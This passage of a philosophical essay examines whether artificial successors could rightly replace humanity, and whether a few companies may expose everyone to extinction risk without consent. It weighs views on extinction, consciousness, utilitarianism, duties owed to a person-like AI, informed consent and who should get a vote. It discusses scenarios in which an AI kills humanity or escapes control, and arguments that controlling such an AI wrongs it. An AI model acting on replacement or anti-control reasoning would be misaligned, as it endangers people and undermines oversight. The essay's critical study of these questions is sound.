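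What a successor could make up for depends on what would be bad about extinction. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state of no longer existing. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short, but people disagree about whether anything else about extinction would be bad.

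On what Torres calls equivalence views, human extinction is bad only because of what it does to its victims. If everybody freely chose to have no children, humanity's end wouldn't be bad at all. If a catastrophe killed everyone, valuable successors would make no difference to the victims, who would still have suffered and lost years of life. Someone could count the successors' happy lives as a separate good. But many people hold an equivalence view because they accept the person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be bad only if it is worse for someone, and nobody is worse off for never having existed. Torres mostly accepts this view and considers extinction by superintelligence unimaginably bad because of the deaths alone.

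On further-loss views, humanity's absence is bad in itself or because of what disappears with it. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys humanity's whole future. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that about 500 trillion people are still to come if humanity lasts another 10 million years with a stable population and lives of 100 years.

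People who hold further-loss views disagree about what the main loss is, and successors could make up for some losses better than others. Torres lists the losses below, and the answers in the second column follow from what each loss involves.

| What would be lost | Could successors preserve it? |
|---|---|
| Happy lives in the future | Yes, if they are conscious and live well |
| The only known beings who can act for moral reasons | Yes, if they can act for such reasons too |
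| Unfinished projects, such as a complete science | Yes, if they want to continue them |
| The memory of people who have died | Only if they choose to keep it |
| Human singing, jokes, friendships and family celebrations | Mostly not |

Pro-extinctionists believe that humanity's absence would be an improvement, though most firmly oppose killing anyone. Their arguments generally don't support the Cosmist position. David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, would object to creating conscious artelects for the same reason he objects to having children. Someone who wants humans gone for the sake of other species would have to consider what a machine civilisation would do to forests and oceans.

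Torres also points out that the word "human" can mislead, because some philosophers use it to cover more than our species. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include non-biological descendants of at least comparable moral status. Under such definitions, an artelect could kill every living person without causing "human extinction", so two people who both promise to prevent human extinction may want opposite outcomes.

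Successors might comfort the people they outlive. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher argues that creating artificial offspring could give people's lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue after their own. That seems plausible if the succession is gradual and friendly, but much less so for people who are watching an artelect kill their families.

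### Whether intelligence brings consciousness or goodness

Successors would have to be conscious to replace most of what humanity would lose. If nothing in the universe could feel or care about anything, it is hard to see whom its future would be good for. Defenders of succession who value intelligence or complexity for its own sake would have to explain why a universe full of intelligent but unconscious machines is better than one with people in it.

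In his case for artificial consciousness, Shiller argues that neurons control behaviour and that engineers can copy what neurons do, so a machine could act just as people do. He concedes that it is open to debate whether the machine would also have experiences like theirs. Artelects are an especially hard case because a system that learned from human writing could describe feelings fluently whether or not it had any. They may still have experiences, but a decision to let them replace humanity would rely on a guess about whether they do, which is the question that matters most.

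Whether more capable successors would also be morally better is a separate question. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) proposes eight principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold and rates his confidence in each. He has low confidence that more sentient beings would be more moral. He has high confidence that their moral views would vary more than human ones, so that the good ones could be better than people can imagine and the evil ones much worse. He acknowledges that no empirical evidence supports the list and that the ratings are only his opinion, but there is no better evidence for the opposite assumption, that greater minds will be kinder.

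If moral truths exist and an artelect could grasp them better than people can, it might reach conclusions that people find repugnant, including that it is morally permitted to eliminate them. The philosopher Regina Rini, whose view is discussed in *Why Should We Build Artificial People?* (Balistreri, 2024), notes this possibility but thinks people should let machines reform morality anyway. However, people would have no way to tell a moral discovery from a disastrous error.

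### Adding up value across lives

Many arguments for successors rest on total utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by the sum of well-being across all lives. Critics have long objected that this view would give all resources to a "utility monster", an imaginary being that gets so much more pleasure from each resource than anyone else that total well-being is highest when it has everything. An artelect could be such a being in reality. According to AI Frontiers, the philosophers Carl Shulman and Bostrom prefer the term "super-beneficiary" and discuss a compromise in which such beings get 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%.

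The essay treats this concession as sinister, but the concession also weakens the case for replacement. If artelects could use the resources of a galaxy, they would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth to humans, so even someone who cares only about total welfare has little reason to want humans gone. Shiller, too, would allow small human communities to remain. The essay argues more convincingly that nobody can control the outcome this precisely. In practice, the choice may be between keeping people in charge and accepting some risk of human extinction for the chance of a vast population of happy machines.

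Adding up welfare also supports the Cosmist position less than it seems to. A large enough number of lives barely worth living would contain more total welfare than a smaller number of excellent ones, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The best use of matter might then be to create an enormous number of simple, mildly contented minds that never explore or discover anything, which is very different from what de Garis hoped for.

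Another, older objection is that the people who die get nothing in return. A patient who accepts a painful operation is also the person who recovers. If an artelect kills eight billion people and then flourishes, its happiness doesn't compensate any of them. Someone can accept this and still think the outcome better overall, but would then have to defend treating people as replaceable containers for well-being.

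### Loyalty to one's own species

Shiller suspects that people resist replacement out of bias, and compares their attachment to humanity to prejudice in favour of one's own race or sex. AI Frontiers compares it to a parent's love and recommends Eigenism, a theory on which a person should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. The theory fits ordinary feelings about families, but it doesn't settle who is connected to whom. Sutton thinks that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring. If connection is what counts, they might be right to care about a machine that learned from humanity's writing.

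Both comparisons are useful, the one with parental loyalty before artelects exist and the one with racism afterwards. A parent may pay for their own child's education before a stranger's, but may not hurt the stranger's child to do it. Similarly, loyalty to humanity could justify declining to create artelects, but not tormenting conscious ones that already exist. Declining to create them differs from racism because no artelect would exist to be harmed by the decision.

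The future victims of climate change don't exist yet, but they will, and they will have to live with the damage. Artelects that nobody builds will never exist, so Shiller could not defend his argument by replying that climate victims don't exist yet either. His argument would then rest only on a comparison between future humans and the happier beings who could have taken their place.

How much that comparison matters depends on what parents owe their children. The ethicist Julian Savulescu holds that people should have the child who can expect the best life. Applied to machines, this principle would always favour artificial children. Balistreri finds it too demanding because the parents' own wishes also count. He prefers the principle that parents should make sure their child can have a good life, even if it isn't the best one available. Human children can usually have a good life, so under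 this principle parents have no duty to replace them with artificial ones.

Balistreri adds, however, that in a society where artificial persons do everything better, humans might lose their jobs, their influence and eventually any prospect of a satisfying life. Parents might then have good reason to prefer artificial children. If he is right, building artificial persons could create the conditions that justify replacing humans, which seems a reason to be careful before building them.

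### Why the impersonal view can favour a long delay

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argues that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed, even though each year of delay in developing advanced technology loses an enormous amount of good. The loss is so large, he argues, because this technology could support huge numbers of happy people across the reachable universe.

Suppose a good future would last a billion years and be equally valuable throughout, and waiting would raise the chance of reaching it from 80% to 81%. Launching now gives an expected 800 million good years. Waiting t years gives 0.81 × (1 billion − t), which is higher if t is less than about 12 million years. By contrast, the best waits for people now alive were mostly a few years or decades.

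The result depends on the delay making the future safer. A pause that achieves nothing is a pure loss, and a permanent ban could lose nearly all of the future's value if a great future needs artelects. So the impersonal view can support waiting for centuries, but it is hard to justify a permanent ban on that view.

If artelects with good lives would be just as valuable as humans, a future without humans could count as a success, and "safer" would mean less likely to produce successors that feel nothing or suffer. People who hold this view should want to know which kind they are building before they build it. Nobody can tell at present, so they have a strong reason to wait, even if they don't mind whether humans survive.

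### Whether intelligence helps a species to last

Those enormous totals also assume that successors would survive for a very long time. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) uses evolutionary history to question this assumption. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have lasted 450 million and cyanobacteria more than 2 billion without anything like general intelligence. Animals that survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago tended to be small and able to eat many kinds of food, and many lived in burrows or water. Klotz also cites a finding that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction. He argues that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that threatens its own species, through inventions such as nuclear weapons, and that even a well-aligned AI would face the same problem.

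The evidence is weak for so large a claim:

- Klotz compares one species with whole groups of related species. Horseshoe crabs are several genera, and mammals as a group are also very old.
- He looks back at groups that happened to survive. He admits this bias, since many simple organisms died out too.
- No animal with general intelligence lived through the ancient mass extinctions, so they can't show how one would have fared.
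- The danger to large-brained mammals comes from long pregnancies, late weaning and small litters, and software that can copy itself has none of these.

Klotz says the most compelling objection to his argument is that intelligence could prevent extinction. Humans might one day deflect an asteroid, which a horseshoe crab will never do. He replies that intelligence has so far produced new dangers faster than protections against them. This worry is fair, but the evidence for it comes from one species over roughly a century.

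His more modest conclusion, that nobody has shown general intelligence to be good for long-term survival, is sound. It matters to the Cosmist because a successor that destroyed itself after a thousand years would leave the universe without humans or artelects. Survival isn't the only thing of value, though, since few people would choose to be a horseshoe crab just because horseshoe crabs have survived for so long.

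### What makers would owe an artelect

If an artelect could be valuable enough to replace people, its makers would have duties to it. Balistreri argues that a machine with the morally important features of a person is a person, and that its makers must not treat it as a tool. This removes the main reason for building one, since companies want AI to do work for them.

The philosopher Steve Petersen has proposed getting round this by designing artificial people who enjoy serving. He sees nothing wrong with this if they are happy and still want to serve after thinking it over. Balistreri answers that this would still be slavery, because the makers would have taken away the machine's chance to choose its own life. Petersen could reply that the machine has lost nothing, since it would never have existed without the plan to make a servant. But parents who had a child in order to have a servant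 would wrong that child, even if its life were worth living.

Balistreri's objection is still too broad, because every maker has to give a mind some initial desires, and humans didn't choose the ones evolution gave them. The wrong seems to lie in fixing the desires so that the mind can't revise them, and in choosing them for the maker's benefit. Balistreri similarly distinguishes programming, which he rejects, from education, which leaves a person able to question what they have learned. He suggests that artificial children should grow up gradually, moving into more adult bodies as they develop, and that nobody should make one that is fully intelligent from the start. It isn't clear whether the training of today's models counts as programming or education in his sense. Models learn from human examples, as people do in education, but training also directly shapes what they tend to do.

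This creates a problem for companies that promise superintelligence under human control. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argues that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. Keeping an artelect under permanent control probably wrongs it if it is a person, but letting it go free may endanger everyone. Controlling an artelect that isn't a person wrongs nobody, but such an artelect is a poor candidate to take humanity's place. The Cosmist argument for the value of artelects is therefore also an argument against building obedient ones.

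The way people treat artelects might affect how they are treated in return. Van Belle has high confidence in what he calls "recurprocity", the principle that a superintelligence would treat weaker beings well in the hope that its own successor would do the same for it. He has low confidence that it would feel any special loyalty to its makers, and high confidence that it would put its own needs ahead of theirs. These principles conflict, so they can't predict much. An artelect could also decide never to build a successor, which would remove its reason for recurprocity. The possibility that a conscious machine could suffer gives its makers a more reliable reason to treat it decently.

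Balistreri concludes that if people can't expect to shape the values of intelligent machines through education, they should prevent machines from becoming persons. That would avoid the wrong and much of the danger, but makers would need to know when a machine is close to becoming a person, and no agreed test exists. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, as Klotz reports, has called for a worldwide moratorium until at least 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness. If the forecasters who expect fully automated AI research in 2027 are right, such a moratorium would have to begin almost immediately.

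## Whether a few people may expose everyone to the risk without consent

A gamble can be good for the people it affects and still be wrong to take without asking them. In his 2025 paper, Häggström approaches this problem with an imagined taxi ride. A passenger is riding with two close relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström assumes that any sane passenger would say no.

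Häggström then compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether OpenAI should release GPT-5. The driver wants to save time and Altman wants to give millions of people a useful product. Both aims are harmless, but both plans carry some risk of killing everyone exposed to them. He thinks the possible loss in each case is many orders of magnitude greater than the possible gain, so Altman should hold back for the same reason the driver should.

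He also argues that three differences between the cases each make Altman's duty of restraint greater. The passengers know the risk is 1%, while nobody has a reliable figure for AI. The crash would kill four people, while a rogue AI might kill eight billion. Finally, the driver asks the passengers, while Altman has not asked the people he would put at risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, which announced a 2025 statement against superintelligence, also complains that no developer has asked humanity whether this is OK.

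The analogy's weak step is its comparison of loss and gain. A passenger with 40 years left who accepts a 1% risk of death loses an average of 146 days of life to save five minutes. An artelect that cured most diseases would offer far more than five minutes, and in Bostrom's life-expectancy model even a large risk could be worth taking. So the analogy fits another commercial product better than it fits an artelect.

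The case also can't show how much asking for consent matters, because the jump is such a bad bet. Suppose instead that the passenger is having a heart attack, and that arriving five minutes sooner would raise their chance of survival from 50% to 60%. Jumping is now a good bet for the passenger, whose chance of survival would be 59% even after counting the risk of a crash. But if the passenger hears the odds and says no, the driver still shouldn't jump. If the passenger says yes, the two healthy relatives would still be taking a 1% risk with no medical benefit. An artelect would create a similar conflict, since the old and sick have the most to gain and some other people would bear the risk for very little benefit.

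Most people have not asked for artelects to be built, so they are also unlike taxi passengers, who asked for a ride. They are more like residents of a block of flats where a neighbour experiments with explosives. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* argues that when company leaders say their technology might kill everyone, the only sane response is to report them to the authorities.

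Scientists have taken a risk like this before. During the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, but in their report they called further work "highly desirable". The report is dated 1946, so it doesn't show exactly how sure they were when the project tested the bomb in July 1945. Hardly anyone outside the project knew about the concern. Häggström compares this with the report OpenAI published when it released GPT-4 in 2023. In it, OpenAI judged that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources, and called for further research. The Manhattan Project shows that a small group can take such a risk in good faith and be right about the physics without having had any permission to take it.

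### What informed consent requires

Medicine has the most developed rules about exposing people to risk. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains, the requirement of informed consent lets one patient with no medical training refuse a treatment that many expert doctors recommend, even when it would help. A Jehovah's Witness, for example, may refuse a blood transfusion that would save their life.

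*The Belmont Report*, a standard American statement of research ethics from the US Department of Health and Human Services, divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers must also tell people that they can withdraw at any time.

**Information.** Researchers seeking consent have to disclose a study's purpose, risks, expected benefits and alternatives. AI companies have done part of this. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned of potentially catastrophic outcomes if development continued unchecked, and that Altman quickly backed him. But while a surgeon can usually say how often an operation has killed people, no comparable record exists for artelects because nobody has ever launched one. That doesn't necessarily rule out consent, since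 bioethicists generally accept that people can consent to an early trial whose side effects nobody knows yet. Withholding relevant evidence can undermine consent, however, and much of the best evidence about AI progress stays inside the companies.

**Comprehension.** The duty to check that people understand a risk grows with the risk, and HHS suggests that researchers sometimes test their understanding. Most of the public would probably do badly on a test about artelects. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts an average manager, who uses AI mostly to search and write better emails, with an Anthropic employee who watches it improve all day and discusses whether it will cure cancer or destroy humankind. The employee knows more about the systems, but nobody understands what life with an artelect would be like. Some philosophers think consent can still be valid if people know how little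 they understand and still choose to go ahead. On that view, people could pass the test by recognizing the limits of their understanding, provided nobody had given them false confidence.

**Voluntariness.** Threats invalidate consent, and a reward can too if it is large enough to stop people thinking clearly about the risk. The promise of centuries of healthy life might do this, though philosophers who have studied such offers think they cloud judgement less often than people fear. Competition between companies is a more serious problem. A dying patient can freely accept a harsh drug because the doctor offering it did not cause the disease. But if companies tell the public to accept a careful firm's artelect because a reckless rival will otherwise build one, the industry itself has removed the option of having no artelect.

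The main difficulty with an enthusiast consenting to the launch of an artelect is that the choice would bind everyone else. Unlike participants in a drug trial, nobody could leave. The encyclopedia suggests that people may not be able to give up the right to stay out of a trial they can't leave. Taken strictly, this would mean that even the enthusiast couldn't consent to a launch, which seems too strong because patients can consent to an anaesthetic even though they can't leave once they are under it.

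A launch therefore fails at least the last test, and would fail the others if it happened today. In medicine, the need for careful consent grows when an intervention is risky, life-changing and morally controversial, and when the person carrying it out has a conflict of interest and little supervision. All of these conditions apply to a company racing to build an artelect.

However, informed consent has never been required for everything that affects people. Governments change traffic rules without asking each citizen, even though the changes affect how many people die on the roads. Asveld (2006) gives another reason why the medical model of consent transfers poorly to technology. The medical profession largely supplies the knowledge that defines health, while engineers work toward aims they agree on with clients and regulators. No profession can tell people what a good future with artelects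 would be, so consenting to such a future would also mean choosing its purpose. People asked only to accept or refuse a finished plan would have no part in that choice.

### The dilemma of unanimity

If everybody has a veto, one refusal is enough to forbid building an artelect. With eight billion people, someone is practically certain to refuse. Even if each person independently had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that everyone would agree would be about one in 3,000. Small children and people in comas couldn't answer.

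Requiring informed consent from everyone affected would forbid almost any large project, and Häggström accepts that it would bring technological progress to a halt. But he also cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks anything weaker than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because it leaves individuals with no right to opt out. So either any one person can stop the project, or some people face the risk against their will. Häggström concluded in 2025 that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't fit engineering projects on this scale, and called for "democratically legitimate collective consent" instead. That would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and he thought neither condition was met.

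In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström writes that requiring literally everyone to agree would be "a bit much", but he thinks at least a "solid majority of the world's population" should consent first.

This is much better than letting a handful of executives decide, but it isn't consent in the medical sense. If two-thirds agreed, about 2.7 billion people would still be exposed against their will. In the original taxi, two passengers who wanted to jump could not consent for the third, but the driver could let that person out first. People who object to building artelects would have no way to get out. When people can't opt out of a decision, a vote may be the fairest method left. It gives the losers a reason to accept the result, but they still haven't consented to the risk.

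The words "solid majority" also leave a lot open:

- The ten most populous countries contain more than half of the world's people, so a majority could exist without a single yes from most countries.
- A majority might consist of people who expect to share in the benefits, and the minority of people who don't. The Belmont Report warns researchers against placing the burdens of a study on groups who are unlikely to gain from it.
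- People might approve "superintelligence" in general, years before anyone knew how a particular system behaved. Bioethicists usually frown on such blanket permission and want consent to something specific.
- The rule treats building as the act that needs permission. If 49% want an artelect and 51% don't, the 49% have to go without, including those who will die of diseases it might have cured.

The last of these seems defensible, because people can reverse a refusal but not a launch, though the reversal may come too late for someone who has a year to live. The other problems call for additional conditions, such as support across many countries and a new decision about each system. A later section covers how large the majority should be and how anyone could enforce its decision.

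### Contractualism and two ways of judging a risk

A vote count doesn't show what people owe the outvoted minority. Contractualism, a theory associated mainly with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, addresses this more directly. It holds that wrong acts are wrong because the people doing them can't justify them to others. An act fails this test if someone could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it.

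*If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an essay from the research group Rethink Priorities, explains contractualism with one of Scanlon's examples. A technician called Jones is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final. Freeing him means cutting the broadcast for ten minutes, which would annoy millions of viewers. Contractualists compare Jones's complaint with each viewer's individually and don't add the viewers' complaints together. Since no viewer has nearly as strong a complaint as Jones, he must be freed.

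Complaints are harder to compare when nobody knows in advance who will be harmed. The *ex ante* version of the theory bases each person's complaint on their prospects before the act, while the *ex post* version bases it on the harm that actually results.

Suppose a vaccine would spare each of a million people a week in bed with fever but kill one of them, and nobody can tell beforehand who that will be. Each person then faces a one-in-a-million chance of death. If each has 40 years left, each loses about 21 minutes of life on average and avoids a week of illness. Everyone has good reason to accept, so the vaccine is permissible on the *ex ante* view. Afterwards, one person has lost 40 years, whereas without the vaccine nobody would have lost more than a week. That person's complaint is by far the largest, so the vaccine is impermissible on the *ex post* view.

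Most people would probably allow the vaccine, which counts in favour of the *ex ante* view. According to *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), *ex post* reasoning also makes the risks of most public policy hard to justify, while a fully *ex ante* contractualism may recommend much the same as cost-benefit analysis. The two agree about the vaccine because everyone has the same prospects, so the best bet for one person is the best bet for all.

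The *ex ante* view has a stranger result when people's prospects differ. Rethink Priorities imagines that Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. A rescuer can remove either Amy's risk or all of theirs. Helping the 200 would save two lives on average, and helping Amy would save only half a life, but on the *ex ante* view the rescuer should probably help Amy because her risk is so much larger.

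Suppose a launch would cure one dying woman, do nothing for anyone else and carry a 1% risk of killing everybody. Her chance of survival would rise from zero to 99%, and everyone else's would fall by one percentage point. By the reasoning used for Amy, her claim should outweigh anyone else's, even though the launch would kill 80 million people on average. That conclusion can't be right, and a contractualist can avoid it by letting many smaller risks add up. Rethink Priorities allows this when the individual claims are close in strength, but 1% and 99% are not close. The *ex ante* view therefore gives people surprisingly little protection from a risk spread over the whole world.

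The *ex post* view doesn't fit an artelect neatly either. The vaccine is sure to kill someone, while a launch might kill everyone or no one. If contractualists discount the possible deaths by their probability, they are close to the *ex ante* view again. If they don't, they would have to forbid almost everything, since nearly any act could kill somebody. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risks they have to live under. This fits the artelect case better, because people whom a company had secretly put at risk would have a complaint even if no one was harmed.

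Arguments for letting people impose risks on others, as drivers do, also commonly rely on compensating the victims. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the *ex ante* view can't explain why victims of such activities are owed compensation. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

Contractualism is more useful for judging who may impose the risk than for setting an acceptable level of risk. Anyone could reasonably reject a principle that lets a company endanger everyone whenever its own leaders think the odds are good enough. The leaders stand to profit, informed people disagree enormously about the odds, and every rival could rely on the same principle. A dying patient might object to a rule that requires asking the public first, because asking takes time. But that objection supports asking soon, and gives the patient little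 reason to want a company's leaders to decide alone.

### Whether using AI counts as consent

Some people reply that the public has already agreed to the risk by using AI. ChatGPT had 100 million active users within two months of its launch, and nobody forced them to sign up.

Use shows that many people want the products that exist now, but not that they accept a risk of extinction. Someone who gets into a taxi agrees to be driven across town, and the driver can't treat this as permission to jump a bridge. The manager in the Axios example has agreed, at most, to a better search engine and help with emails. Many users also know little about the risks, and some use AI only because they are afraid of falling behind at work. People who have never used a chatbot would also be exposed.

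A defender could answer that users pay for the research, so they share some responsibility for where it leads. That may be true, but people can contribute to a risk without agreeing to it, and they can't agree to it for their neighbours.

Companies don't normally need the public's permission to sell a product that people can decline, although third parties may have a complaint about pollution or the use of their writing. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* therefore overstates its case when it complains that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked people whether they wanted chatbots. The objection is much stronger for artelects, which nobody could decline. The essay also quotes someone inside the industry who talked about having people elect representatives to a governance board, because an outsider would want to know why so few people "get to decide what happens to me".

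### Whether delay needs consent too

Nobody consented to ageing and disease either, and Bostrom stresses that people will keep dying of them during any delay. If exposing people to death requires their consent, perhaps delaying also requires the consent of those who would die in the meantime.

One answer is that no one inflicts ageing on anyone, whereas a company that launches an artelect is acting on other people. Doctors respect this difference when they let a patient refuse treatment and die. But a patient who refuses a transfusion risks only their own life, whereas a public that refuses artelects may keep a cure from people who want one. Even in medicine, a patient's right to refuse is weaker when refusing puts others in serious danger.

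Bostrom's point is a good argument against giving each person a veto. If both launching and waiting needed everyone's agreement, neither would be permissible, yet humanity has to do one or the other. But the point gives little reason to skip the question of consent altogether. When both options put people's lives at risk, those people have more reason to want a say in the choice. Asking them also need not cause any deaths if it happens while the technology is still being developed.

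### Whether hypothetical consent is enough

Doctors sometimes treat an unconscious patient on the grounds that the patient would have agreed. Someone might similarly argue that sensible people would accept a gamble that greatly lengthens their expected lives, so they need not be asked.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doctors rely on this reasoning in emergencies, when they can't get an answer in time and have no sign that the patient would object. Unlike these patients, most people are able to answer. Häggström also doubts that they would say yes. He suspects that an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would think the question was crazy rather than name 95%, 20% or even 1%. Both he and the people who assume a yes are guessing.

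A defender could say that people would agree to the risk if they were fully informed and rational, even if they refuse now. Kant connected respect for people with what they could rationally agree to rather than what they actually say. Häggström calls the argument a kind of paternalism. He isn't against all paternalism, but he rejects a version that seeks very long lives for people at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

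The argument also gives too much power to whoever describes the rational person. Bostrom's results depend heavily on how much people discount the future and how much they value extra years, and rational people differ about both. A calculation of what rational people would choose may be good evidence for the public to consider, but it can't replace the public's decision.

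## Who has a claim to be heard, including other species

If the public should decide whether to build artelects, someone first has to say who the public is. A vote can't settle this, because people would need to know who may take part, and an earlier vote on that question would raise the same difficulty. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

The question of who should get a say also arises in ordinary politics. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius gives the example of the Good Friday Agreement, the peace deal for Northern Ireland. Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland each held a referendum, while the British government acted for people in Great Britain. An old-style unionist and an Irish nationalist could both be sincere democrats, yet the unionist might have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, and the nationalist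 would have considered those borders arbitrary.

In *Democratically Binding*, the political theorist Robert Goodin (2011) rejects the view that we should accept existing communities as they are and ask only how they govern themselves. On that view, there would be nothing undemocratic about a country where only one person in a thousand may vote, and campaigners for votes for women and the working class would have had no democratic argument. That seems a good reason to look for a principle that existing borders could fail to meet.

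### The people affected and the people bound

Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* identifies two leading principles for deciding who gets a say. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests a decision affects. The all-subjected principle includes everyone under the decision's authority, which usually means everyone who must obey the resulting law.

A national vote can approve an artelect without the consent of most of the people it would put at risk. Suppose a country with about 4% of the world's people, roughly the share of the United States, holds a referendum on letting a company launch an artelect, and 60% vote yes. Even if all 320 million residents vote, the yes votes number 192 million, or 2.4% of humanity. Nearly 7.7 billion people elsewhere face the same risk of extinction without a vote.

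Under the all-subjected principle this may be perfectly democratic, because the law binds only people and companies in that country. Arrhenius imagines a similar case in which the US government plans a nuclear test and lets its citizens vote on the site. They choose one near the border, so that the fallout lands on Mexicans. In a milder, real case, Sweden put a nuclear power plant at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen. The whole city lies within 40 kilometres of the plant, but Danes had hardly any democratic influence over the choice.

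These cases may be about basic rights, since Mexicans have a right not to be poisoned however Americans vote. Fung and Gray note in *The All-Affected Principle* that an apparent breach of the principle may turn out to be a breach of rights instead. Rights give foreigners a good objection to a reckless launch, but they do little for a foreigner who wants an artelect built. If the same country banned artelects, a dying patient abroad might lose a possible cure but could hardly claim a right to a machine that nobody has built. The all-affected principle gives that patient a say too.

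The all-subjected principle may also cover more people than it first appears to. Arrhenius points out that South Africa could prosecute anyone who went there and broke its laws, so in a sense those laws bind everyone. Goodin adds in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that states increasingly write laws for foreigners abroad, such as laws against terrorism, and have long claimed the right to prosecute anyone who counterfeits their money. If an artelect gave one government effective control over the rest of the world, everyone would live under a power that only a small fraction of them had voted to create. The all-subjected and all-affected principles therefore give more similar answers about artelects than about most technologies. Arrhenius treats being bound by a law as just one way of being affected.

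In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius (2004) also rejects the idea that such a principle must be approved by a vote. He distinguishes the ideal of fairly shared power from the practical methods people use to approximate it, and holds that people have to judge the ideal by argument, as they would any other theory. He notes that no utilitarian thinks the utilitarian principle should settle what well-being is. In an early draft, he suggested that the chain of votes would end once everybody was included, but he later decided this was wrong because nothing guarantees that each round would bring more people in.

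This deals with the logical puzzle, but whoever applies the theory may have an interest in the answer. A company that considers its artelect safe will also think that foreigners have little to fear from it, and so little claim to be asked. As long as informed people seriously dispute the risk, the company's estimate shouldn't decide who gets a say.

### How much say each person should have

Arrhenius thinks people's influence should depend on how much they have at stake. Residents of the country in the example would probably share more of the profits, which would entitle them to more influence per person than outsiders, but probably not to half of the total. If each resident had three times as much at stake as each outsider, the residents' 4% would count as 12 against the outsiders' 96, giving them about 11% of the total influence. To deserve half, each resident would need 24 times as much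 at stake as each outsider, which is hard to believe when the main thing at stake is a person's life.

In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby compare this sort of weighting with a proposal that gives everyone the same total voting power to spread across decisions as they like. Someone who thought artelects mattered more than anything else could use all their votes on that issue. This would capture how strongly people feel, but people who had never heard of artelects would have almost no influence over a risk to their own lives.

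### Whether everyone would vote on everything

The usual objection to the all-affected principle is that it includes far too many people. In 2007 Goodin argued that the principle must cover everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, because who is actually affected often depends on what the voters decide. Since people could always spend money or time on something else, almost anyone might have an interest in almost any decision. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) quotes Goodin as accepting that the principle would ideally give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

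Goodin argues that including too many people does no harm, because people with nothing at stake would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz replies that people often vote out of prejudice, or because they want to control how their neighbours live. If a thousand affected people voted alongside a million unaffected people, he says, the thousand would no longer control their own fate.

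Even truly random votes wouldn't cancel out exactly. If a million people voted at random, the gap between yes and no would average about 800 votes, nearly as many as the whole affected group has. If that group split 600 to 400, the side its majority chose would win only about 58% of the time.

Arrhenius tries to avoid Goodin's conclusion by looking at what a particular choice puts at stake. Suppose that building an artelect would give one country 10 units of benefit and everyone else 10 units of harm, while not building would give the country 5 units of benefit and leave everyone else at zero. The difference between the two outcomes is 5 units for the country and 10 for everyone else, whichever option wins. Outsiders therefore have a stake even if the country doesn't build, and we can decide who has a claim without first knowing the result. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*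 (2012) also defends the narrower version of the principle against Goodin.

Arrhenius adds that having a say needn't mean having a vote. The philosopher Robert Nozick ridiculed the principle by imagining four men who propose to the same woman and asking whether all five should vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius answers that she should have a veto, because the choice matters so much to her, while her suitors may send flowers and plead their case.

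Lagerspetz still doubts that the principle can draw boundaries once a world vote is impractical. It doesn't follow that the next largest group should decide. This matters for artelects because people may assume that if the world can't vote, the country where the company happens to be based should.

The complaint about including too many people is much weaker against a vote on launching an artelect. Most decisions barely affect people on the other side of the world, but a launch could kill them. The complaint is stronger against the smaller decisions that lead up to a launch, such as approving a data centre or letting automated researchers run another round of development, because a world vote on each of these would be absurd. Fung and Gray describe weaker forms of influence that might suit these decisions better, including a right to speak at a hearing and a duty on decision-makers to review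 the effects on outsiders.

The wording of the question also matters. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues that people need to settle three things at the same time: who decides, whom the decision covers and what is on the agenda. "May this company build a data centre here?" sounds like a local matter, even if a yes makes it much more likely that the company will also be allowed to take a risk with everyone's life, which does not sound local.

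### Children and future people

Even a vote of every adult in the world would leave out many of the people affected. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15 (Baum, 2020, *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*). These children are already alive, and they have the most years to lose if a launch goes wrong.

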